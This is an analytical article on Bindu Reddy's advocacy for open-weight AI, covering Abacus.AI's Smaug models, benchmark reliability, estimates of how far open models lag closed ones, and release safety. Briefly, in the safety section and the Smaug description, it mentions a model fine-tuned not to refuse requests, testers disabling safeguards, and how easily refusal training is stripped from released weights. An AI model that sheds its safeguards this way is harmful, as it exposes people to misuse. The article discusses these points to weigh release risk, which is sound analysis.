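# Bindu Reddy's case for open-source AI and open-weight models

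## Who Bindu Reddy is and what Abacus.AI gains from open models

Bindu Reddy is the co-founder and chief executive of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI assistants and agents (programs that use a model to plan a task and carry it out with other software). Reddy is a prominent advocate of AI models that anyone can download and run. In posts on X and in interviews, Reddy argues that these models will catch up with the ones that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep private, and that publishing models is safer than keeping them secret and stops a few firms from controlling the technology. Abacus.AI builds on such models and publishes its own versions, so Reddy has a financial stake in the debate.

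Before Abacus.AI, Reddy was head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Slides and Blogger, and then co-founded Post Intelligence, which served social media influencers and was bought by Uber. Reddy then ran Amazon Web Services' AI verticals group, which created Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, according to TWIML's short biography, *Bindu Reddy*. In 2019 Reddy co-founded RealityEngines.AI, which raised $5.25 million that June and became Abacus.AI in July 2020, according to *Press*, the company's list of its news coverage. The list includes a June 2019 Business Insider headline that gave the company's purpose as to "liberate AI from Big Tech's grip."

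### What "open" means

In practice, a trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file, and customers send requests to the developer or a licensed partner. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file so that anyone with enough computing power can run it or train it further.

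Open-source AI is a stricter term. A model is open source if its developer also releases enough of the code and information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it, with the legal rights to do so. There is no settled test, but Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) sets the bar at the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tooling and either the training data or a documented, auditable account of it. James Landay, who directs the institute, calls releasing weights alone "open distribution."

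Kimi K3 can be downloaded, but it isn't open source. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, in July 2026. The licence, quoted in full in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. This applies to any company that sells access to models as a service and whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Open-source software licences let anyone use the code for any purpose, so this clause alone disqualifies Kimi K3. Willison points out that Moonshot consistently uses the term "open weight" instead.

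Reddy uses "open source" loosely, usually for any model with public weights. Most of Reddy's claims about open-source AI are therefore about open-weight models, and it's fairer to test them that way.

### Smaug-72B and the leaderboard

Abacus.AI's best-known open models all start from another company's weights. Abacus.AI fine-tunes them, which means training them further on chosen examples. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it can change a model's behavior considerably. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to show that the fine-tuned model is better.

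In February 2024 Abacus.AI released Smaug-72B, which Reddy called the world's best open-source foundation model. The evidence was its score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Abacus.AI reported in *Smaug arrives!*, its release page, that the model averaged 80.48% across the leaderboard's six tests and was the first open model to pass 80%. The next-best open model was nearly two points behind.

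Calling Smaug-72B a "foundation model" was generous, because Abacus.AI had made it by fine-tuning MoMo-72B, itself a fine-tune of Qwen-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Smaug-72B carried Qwen's licence. Abacus.AI contributed new training data and a new training method, DPO-Positive.

The method repairs a fault in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common technique that learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one bad. DPO tries to increase this quantity, where "old" is the model before training and "new" is the model during it:

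> margin = log(new probability of good ÷ old probability of good) − log(new probability of bad ÷ old probability of bad)

Suppose the probability of the good answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and that of the bad one from 0.09 to 0.01. The margin is −0.69 + 2.20, or about 1.5. DPO rewards this change, although the model is now half as likely to give the good answer. Abacus.AI's researchers found that this happens when the two answers are nearly identical, such as two solutions to a maths problem that differ by one digit. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the good answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. In the example, the penalty is 0.69 times a weight the developer picks, so any weight above about 2.2 makes the margin negative, and training no longer rewards the change.

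The method has had some use elsewhere. The team behind Bielik, a Polish language model, tried several ways of training on preferences and chose DPO-Positive (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025).

The leaderboard score is harder to interpret. Abacus.AI trained Smaug-72B on preference pairs it made from ARC, HellaSwag and MetaMath. ARC and HellaSwag are two of the leaderboard's six tests, and MetaMath's problems derive partly from the training questions of a third, GSM8K. Using a test's training questions is legitimate, but it tends to raise the score on that test more than it improves the model in general. Abacus.AI also ran a tool that looks for signs that a model has already seen the test questions. Smaug-72B scored 1.00 on GSM8K, the worst possible result. MoMo-72B also scored 1.00 and Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 0.89, so the tool may simply give high scores on that test. There is no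 sign in these results that Abacus.AI's training made any contamination on GSM8K worse.

In mid-2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on benchmark data, particularly for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On the harder replacement tests, the top model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged only 43.02 on a rescaled score. Smaug-72B came sixth in the first ranking, and Hugging Face listed it among the models whose positions had stayed relatively stable. So it was a strong open model for its time, even if a score of 80% on the old tests no longer meant much. On 14 March 2025 the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead."

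### The 2026 models

Abacus.AI revived the Smaug name on 10 September 2026 in a press release, *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The three main models are all aimed at agents. Smaug Flash is based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Smaug Mini on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, and Smaug Agentic on Kimi K3. A fourth, Smaug-Uncensored, is a Qwen model trained not to refuse requests. For training data, the company combined human-curated records of agents doing real work with synthetic examples.

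The first set of results, from *Introducing the Smaug Line*, uses LiveBench, a benchmark Abacus.AI helped create. Each cell shows the base model's score, then the Smaug model's.

| LiveBench category | Smaug Flash | Smaug Mini | Smaug Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 46.8 → 61.1 | 61.4 → 60.8 | 62.2 → 64.6 |
| Coding | 75.0 → 77.1 | 75.7 → 75.4 | 81.4 → 82.5 |
| Data analysis | 79.3 → 79.1 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 78.7 → 79.9 |
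| Instruction following | 65.5 → 69.3 | 72.7 → 73.9 | 71.4 → 71.0 |
| Language | 79.2 → 79.2 | 74.3 → 77.0 | 85.5 → 84.4 |
| Mathematics | 86.8 → 90.1 | 86.2 → 89.7 | 84.4 → 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 86.2 | 80.0 → 82.8 | 90.7 → 90.3 |
| Overall | 74.2 → 77.4 | 75.3 → 76.9 | 79.2 → 79.5 |

Abacus.AI ran the Smaug Flash comparison itself, using the same software and questions for both models. For Smaug Mini and Smaug Agentic, it used scores from LiveBench's public leaderboard. Smaug Mini got slightly worse at agentic coding, and Smaug Agentic fell in four of seven categories, although the company describes the gains as consistent, including in agentic coding. The only large improvement was Smaug Flash's 14.3 points in agentic coding, which accounts for nearly two thirds of its overall gain.

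On other benchmarks the gains look bigger, but the comparisons are weaker. An asterisk marks a base score that Abacus.AI took from published figures.

| Benchmark | Smaug Flash | Smaug Mini | Smaug Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 25.1* → 38.8 | 37.3 → 41.8 | 30.8* → 31.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (coding) | 54.2* → 73.3 | 42.3† → 55.8 | – |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 54.4* → 56.6 | – | 67.5* → 69.9 |
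| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 79.5† → 82.0 | – |
| JobBench (agent tasks) | – | 33.4† → 50.5 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | – | – | 93.5* → 94.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | – | – | 74.7* → 75.7 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | – | – | 58.7* → 60.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | – | – | 88.3* → 86.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | – | – | 81.6* → 81.0 |

Abacus.AI gives two conflicting sources for the scores marked with daggers. In *Research*, a longer account of the same tests, it presents Qwen's 79.5, 42.3 and 33.4 first as results of its own runs and then, in the notes on Smaug-Uncensored, as figures from Qwen's model card. The conflict matters most for JobBench, where Smaug Mini's gain is largest. Abacus.AI trained Smaug-Uncensored to stop refusing requests, not to be a better agent, yet it scored 50.3 on JobBench, almost the same as Smaug Mini. The likeliest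 explanation is that much of Smaug Mini's 17-point gain comes from how Abacus.AI ran the test.

Smaug Agentic's Terminal-Bench result has a similar problem, though Abacus.AI discloses this one. A score on this test depends partly on the agent software around the model. Moonshot got 88.3 for Kimi K3 with its own software, Kimi Code, while Abacus.AI got 86.5 for Smaug Agentic with Terminus 2. According to a note in the model card, *Smaug Agentic 2.8T*, the model scored 76.4 with Kimi Code, about 12 points below Kimi K3, its base model. The DeepSWE figure is from Abacus.AI's best run and is not an average.

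The better evidence for Smaug Agentic is about its behaviour. Abacus.AI ran it and Kimi K3 on the same 288 SciCode problems with identical settings and measured how much each model wrote while reasoning. The median length hardly changed, but the 99th percentile fell from 96,112 characters for Kimi K3 to 59,902 for Smaug Agentic. Kimi K3 reached the length limit on two problems, and Smaug Agentic never did. This is useful for a company that pays for every word its agents produce, but it's a modest change to a model that Moonshot built.

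### How Abacus.AI makes its money

Abacus.AI's main consumer product is ChatLLM, a subscription that starts at $10 a month and gives access to more than 100 models. In *Open-Source Generative AI*, a page about its commitment to open models, the company advertises two closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's agents also switch between closed models and its own fine-tuned models.

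A reseller like Abacus.AI collects a subscription and pays for the computing behind each answer, so it gains whenever a cheaper model can do the same job. The company explains in *Research* that it developed the new Smaug models because running its own agents at scale was "expensive and fragile." Open weights also give it bargaining power, since a supplier that raises its prices has to compete with models that are free to download. Reddy warns that businesses relying only on closed models are at the mercy of their providers, which applies to Abacus.AI as well as to its customers.

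Reddy's commercial interest in open models doesn't make her wrong, and it is less one-sided than it looks. Abacus.AI needs cheap, interchangeable models, so a price war between closed laboratories would help it too. Open weights also aren't always free to a reseller. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes the $20 million threshold in Kimi K3's licence as "comically low," since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Smaug Agentic inherits that licence. Whether Abacus.AI needs an agreement with Moonshot depends on its revenue and on whether its products count as selling a model as a service.

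LiveBench creates a more direct conflict of interest, because Abacus.AI ranks models on it while selling access to many of them and entering its own. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with Abacus.AI as sponsor. Eight of the paper's 18 authors, including the first four, listed the company as their affiliation, and the others came from Nvidia and four universities.

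The benchmark's original design limits what a biased owner could do. The questions came from recent sources such as maths competitions and news articles, so models were unlikely to have trained on them, and each had an objectively correct answer that a program could check. The team released the code and the models' answers, and planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month and withhold the new ones for a month. The early results also didn't favour open models or Abacus.AI. Closed models took the top 11 places, led by OpenAI's o1-preview at 64.7. Llama 3.1 405B came 12th with 51.1, and Abacus.AI's own Dracarys2 came 14th with 50.1.

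Outside researchers still use LiveBench. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, includes LiveBench data on 58 models. But the benchmark has changed. Abacus.AI now says that it includes long tasks, such as building a compiler, and that scoring relies on hidden tests, judges or rubrics as well as reference data. White and colleagues had avoided AI judges because such judges make mistakes and can favour their own answers. Hidden tests keep the answers out of training data, but they also make the scores harder for outsiders to check. There is no evidence that Abacus.AI has tilted the rankings. Still, it makes the Smaug models and helps run LiveBench, so their LiveBench scores deserve less weight than scores from an independent tester.

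### Where Reddy's words come from

Reddy argues mostly in short posts on X, many of which survive only in reposts and summaries of varying quality. Blockchain.News' *abacusai AI News List*, for example, paraphrases posts from the company's account. Its entry for 19 November 2025 attributes to Abacus.AI the claim that open models cut running costs by up to ten times. The entry is good evidence of the post's date and gist but poor evidence of its wording. An original post with its date is much better evidence, especially for a forecast, because a few months can decide whether Reddy was right.

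Dates need checking even in the company's own records. *Press* lists a VentureBeat article about the Dracarys models under August 2023, but the year is almost certainly 2024, because the entries on either side are from August and September 2024.

The longest interview is White's *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, on the technology news site GeekWire. A disclaimer at the end states that GeekWire's newsroom and editorial staff had no part in it, though it looks like journalism. The introduction calls betting against Reddy's vision "increasingly unwise." Two of Reddy's answers contain rocket emojis, which suggests that Reddy wrote them rather than spoke them. The page is undated, but Reddy talks about Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 as current models, which points to early 2026. White asks where closed models are still better, and Reddy answers directly, but White never asks what Abacus.AI stands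 to gain from open models.

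## Will open-weight models match closed ones?

When White asked which closed models were still better, Reddy named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the one to use for the hardest reasoning. Reddy thought open models would probably be as good as that version of Opus within half a year, and added that the gap was closing every month and that the advantage of closed models was temporary.

"Catching up" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. It can mean that some future open model will reach today's best closed score, that the lag (the time open models take to match closed ones) is shrinking, or that the best open and closed models will be equally good on the same date.

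Suppose closed models gain two points a month on some benchmark, and open models follow exactly five months behind. The best closed model scores 60 today and the best open one 50. In five months an open model will score 60, so anyone who predicted that open models would reach today's best score will be right. By then, though, the best closed model will score 70. In symbols, if C(t) is the best closed score at time t, O(t) the best open score and L the lag, then:

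> O(t) = C(t − L)

As long as the lag L stays at five months, open models will reach today's closed score five months from now, but they will never catch up. If closed models sped up to four points a month and the lag stayed the same, the score gap would double to 20 points.

### The Opus 4.5 forecast

The interview is undated. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which Reddy calls arguably the best open model, on 27 January 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, on 5 February. Reddy probably gave the interview between those dates or not long after, so the six months ended in late July or early August.

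Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These are the scores that matter for the forecast:

| Model | Weights | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | closed | 24 November 2025 | 149.89 |
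| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | open | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in early April, and Kimi K2.6 passed it two weeks later, less than three months after the interview's earliest likely date. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis reached the same result with different tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 4.5 had been out for 4.8 months when Kimi K2.6 overtook it.

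Open models had gone further by Reddy's deadline. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) had already scored Kimi K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, which is also an average of many tests. It had judged the model comparable to Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, effectively tied with Kimi K3 on that index.

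So Reddy was right, with months to spare. The forecast was also safer than it sounds. Opus 4.5 was already two months old, so Reddy was giving open models about eight months in total to match it. Around the same time, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who builds open models, told Turing Post that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind. Reddy's forecast fits within that range, even though Lambert doesn't think open models will ever catch up.

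Opus 4.5 was also fairly easy to match on the ECI, where GPT-5 had scored slightly higher in August 2025. People valued Opus 4.5 for qualities that benchmarks measure poorly. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 beat it on their tests but wasn't better to use, and Reddy praised its reliability. Moonshot's models got worse on one measure of reliability in 2026. Artificial Analysis records how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know, and this rate rose from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for Kimi K3. An open model had matched Opus 4.5's scores by April, but it's less certain that one had matched its reliability.

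### How long is the lag?

There is a simple formula for the lag in yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Take an open model that came out on date D, and find the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least as high:

> lag = D − T

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model in the table above to reach that level, on 18 November 2025, 153 days (five months) earlier.

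Another reasonable measure gives a longer gap. Kimi K2.6 never matched Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points more. The best closed model in the table that it beat was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, 256 days before Kimi K2.6. So the level that Kimi K2.6 reached was five months old, but open models had needed more than eight months to pass GPT-5, and the same five rows support both figures.

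Epoch AI averages the lag over time so that its estimate doesn't depend on a single pair of models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months.

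This test is generous, because an open model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also warns that it may underestimate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

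Epoch AI's figures don't support Reddy's claim that the gap is closing every month. Its previous estimate of the gap, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Cloutier and colleagues report that the time open models take to match closed ones has halved with each era of language models. They define three eras, each with its own benchmarks, because a test that separates the models of one era is too easy for those of the next. Within each era, they measure how long open models took to match the closed model that started it.

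| Era | Closed model that started it | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

(The 17 months run from OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 to Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024.)

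Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last depends on which model marks the start of the agentic era. If it is GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, open models took six months to catch up, and the catch-up time has fallen by less than a third since the previous era.

The last column matters more because closed laboratories now release models about four times as often as they did in the first era. In the time open models took to match each era's starting model, OpenAI and Anthropic went through roughly 2.4 release intervals in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. This doesn't prove that the gap has stayed the same, since new releases may well be smaller improvements than they used to be. But open models can match an era's first model sooner without getting closer to the newest one.

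### The prediction for 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed how much the choice of test matters when measuring the lag between open-weight and closed models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*).

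Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The improvement had come largely from coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately. Dborin meant the title as a joke about the straight line.

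The line was wrong. A new comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, put Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. That 93-day lag is short, but it's close to the 3.4 months that yaroslavvb had calculated for the best open model in June, using a different index.

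The difference in scores rose and fell in the meantime. In July Kimi K3 scored 57, 3 points behind the 60 that yaroslavvb had listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then released new flagship models, and by October the difference was 12 points. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the difference to 3 points once its weights were public, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch. People's Daily reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that Moonshot had published the weights by late November. But by 4 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis revised its index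 during these months, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern looks much more like open models repeatedly narrowing a gap that closed models widen again than like a steady decline.

Measuring the lag only to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch date understates it by several weeks, because the model was, for practical purposes, closed until Moonshot published the weights.

The lag is longer on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly in September. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported in August 2026 that the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

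The difference was starkest in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work in which an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and Kimi K3 passed none. Some closed models also did badly, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 0.8%, and such a strict pass mark can make a moderate difference in quality look enormous. But companies want agents to do this kind of work, and an open model that comes close to the frontier on a general index may be far behind it on a particular job.

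### What a leaderboard score leaves out

Reddy made a similar point in 2024 about Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model that had reached fifth place on the LMSYS leaderboard, now usually called Chatbot Arena. People there see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a chess-style rating, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time (Tunguz, 2026).

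According to Bhavsar's *Is Llama 3 better than GPT4?*, Reddy attributed Llama 3's success to training data that ran to December 2023, which was recent at the time, and to the model refusing fewer requests than its rivals. When Reddy excluded refusals, Llama 3 fell below Claude.

Refusals can reverse a ranking even when nobody votes unfairly. Suppose Claude refuses 10% of requests and loses all of those votes, but wins 52% of the rest. Its overall share is 0.9 × 52%, or just under 47%, so it ranks below a model whose answers people like less. Users whose requests Claude would refuse have good reason to prefer Llama 3, but the leaderboard had the order wrong for everyone else. The effect of recent training data is harder to establish because Llama 3 differed from its rivals in many other ways. Reddy advocates open models, so she deserves some credit for an analysis that made one look worse.

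The same caution applies to the indexes behind the lag estimates. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on the Intelligence Index in August, but they have different strengths. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*, GLM-5.3 scores 41.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, and Kimi K3 scores 12.6%. Kimi K3 leads by 26.9% to 17.9% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to 佘, almost level with the 66.4 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the test conditions were similar, Moonshot removed one of Kimi K3's worst weaknesses in about three months. A buyer can learn more from that improvement than from a few points on an average.

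### Lambert's objection, and whether it matters

Lambert expects the gap to last mainly because the leading closed laboratories have more money. He told Turing Post that Chinese laboratories have talent comparable to that of OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less computing power and less ability to buy data. The Allen Institute spent millions of dollars on synthetic training data for its Olmo 3 model, while the leading closed laboratories spend closer to billions on computing. The advantage is also self-reinforcing, because a model already good at a task can help produce the training data for the next one.

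In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that closed laboratories have large numbers of people doing real work with their coding agents and could train directly on that feedback. He thinks this is the first clear technical area in which they can dominate. He also expects Chinese laboratories to run into funding trouble first, possibly in late 2026, with the effects on their models visible three to nine months later.

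The weak point in this argument is that resources have been unequal for years, yet the closed laboratories' lead did not grow from the second half of 2025 onwards. Lambert admits to being surprised by this, given how much more computing power they had. One explanation is that copying is cheaper than inventing, so open laboratories need only a fraction of the budget to stay a few months behind. That would explain a stable lag, but it wouldn't give them a way to overtake.

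The usual reply is that open-weight models don't need to match closed ones. If an open model can do a job well enough, price matters more than whether a better model exists. Reddy made this argument to White. She called price relative to performance the most important benchmark of 2026, and defined price as the cost of finishing a task, not the cost per word.

On that definition, the savings are large for models well behind the frontier and small for those near it. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task on its index:

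| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 44 | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 51 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 57 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | above 57 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | about the same as Kimi K3 | $1.80 |

Kimi K3 cost only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was better. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 96% less but was much weaker. Tunguz compared list prices in the same month and found that the median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

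How much this helps depends on whether the tasks stay the same. For a fixed task such as sorting invoices, an open model eventually becomes good enough, and after that its lag behind closed models doesn't matter. Interconnects predicts that open models will take a growing share of such repetitive work. But it also argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and anyone who wants to do those tasks right away has to pay for a closed model.

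Abacus.AI's agents use both kinds of model, and in a June 2026 post Reddy described a division of labour in which closed models plan and open models do the work. If an open model costs a tenth as much and produces 90% of the text, the bill falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19% of what it would cost to use the closed model throughout. The saving shrinks if the open model makes mistakes that the planner has to find and correct. The open model therefore has to carry out each step reliably, but it doesn't have to match the best closed model.

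## Does releasing weights make AI safer?

Reddy told White that she was at first sympathetic to concerns about AI safety. She changed her mind because the predicted disasters "simply haven't materialized," even though anyone can now download far more powerful models. Her argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can download models much stronger than GPT-3, which OpenAI once considered too dangerous to release.
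2. The disasters people predicted haven't happened.
3. Fear of releasing models is therefore misplaced.
4. The larger danger is that the United States falls behind China.

The fourth step doesn't depend on the third. Someone could agree that falling behind is dangerous and still think some models are too risky to publish.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2 and GPT-3

Reddy's example fits GPT-2 better than GPT-3. In February 2019 OpenAI said it wouldn't immediately release the full GPT-2 or its code because of the danger of misuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk*. Many academic researchers called the danger overblown, and some people suspected a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then released a partial version, and the full model a few months later.

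When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered access through its own servers, arguing that this made it easier to respond to misuse. Developers had to join a waiting list while OpenAI vetted them by hand, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. That headline still links GPT-3 to the "too dangerous" label, even though OpenAI had released the model under these controls.

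The mistake doesn't weaken Reddy's argument much. Free models are now far better than GPT-2 or GPT-3, and the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI hesitated to publish have been public since 2019 without causing a disaster. EleutherAI, a research group that set out to build and release a model similar to GPT-3, argued that publishing it would let more people do safety research.

### From past releases to future ones

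The second step is mostly right. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argued for tighter conditions on releases but acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. But "disaster" is a high bar, and Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, pointed out that people use open models to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of others without their consent.

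Security also got worse after Reddy's interview. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites, and that some sites went offline while their owners made fixes. This should not count against open weights without evidence that an open model played a part.

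Each harmless release is some evidence that release is safer than people feared, so Özcan and colleagues go a little too far when they warn that the absence of catastrophe "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety." But Reddy overestimates how much harmless releases show about the safety of the next, stronger model.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no model, however capable, would be dangerous to release. Otherwise, models become dangerous to release above some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere on a capability scale from 0 to 100. Developers then release models up to level 60, and nothing terrible happens.

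| | Before any release | After harmless releases up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no threshold exists | 50% | 71% |
| Chance that a threshold exists | 50% | 29% |
| Chance that it lies between 60 and 70 | 5% | 7% |

The harmless releases make it more likely that there is no threshold. They also make the step from 60 to 70 look riskier than it did at the start, because any threshold must be in the range that's left. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Reddy is right to worry less overall than she did at first, but she can't infer that the next release will be as harmless as the last.

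### What a release adds

The danger of a particular release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model capable of harm can still have a low marginal risk if attackers already have something just as good.

The answer depends a lot on what the model is compared with, as tests of Kimi K3 show. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

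Kimi K3 may have added something despite these results, because the testers had switched off the American closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

Suppose attacks using the best closed model succeed 70% of the time when nothing blocks them, and its developer blocks 95% of them. Attacks using Kimi K3 succeed 10% of the time, and nobody blocks them.

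> closed model: 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%
>
> Kimi K3: 10%
>
> marginal risk: 10% − 3.5% = 6.5 percentage points

If the closed developer blocks only 80% of attacks, attackers succeed 14% of the time with the closed model. That is better than they would do with Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 would add nothing. The two models are equally useful to attackers when the developer blocks about 86% of attacks. An open release therefore matters more when closed models have better safeguards.

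The blocking rates are made up, and one success in ten is a very rough estimate of Kimi K3's ability. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and real attackers can try more than once. Still, the example shows why "closed models can already do this" isn't a complete answer.

Which open model came before matters just as much. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at cyber tasks in June, reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. If each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the one before, every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing.

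Other results from 2026 partly support both sides. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models achieved on about half the tasks. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI regards open-weight models' lag of several months behind closed models as time for defenders to prepare.

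Even Moonshot treats the danger as real. In October it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This may last longer than training a model to refuse requests. AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

### What outsiders can learn from weights

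Another argument for openness is that outsiders can find and repair a model's faults. Reddy told White that open models let companies "truly understand their workings and limitations." In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Xu borrows the open-source software saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

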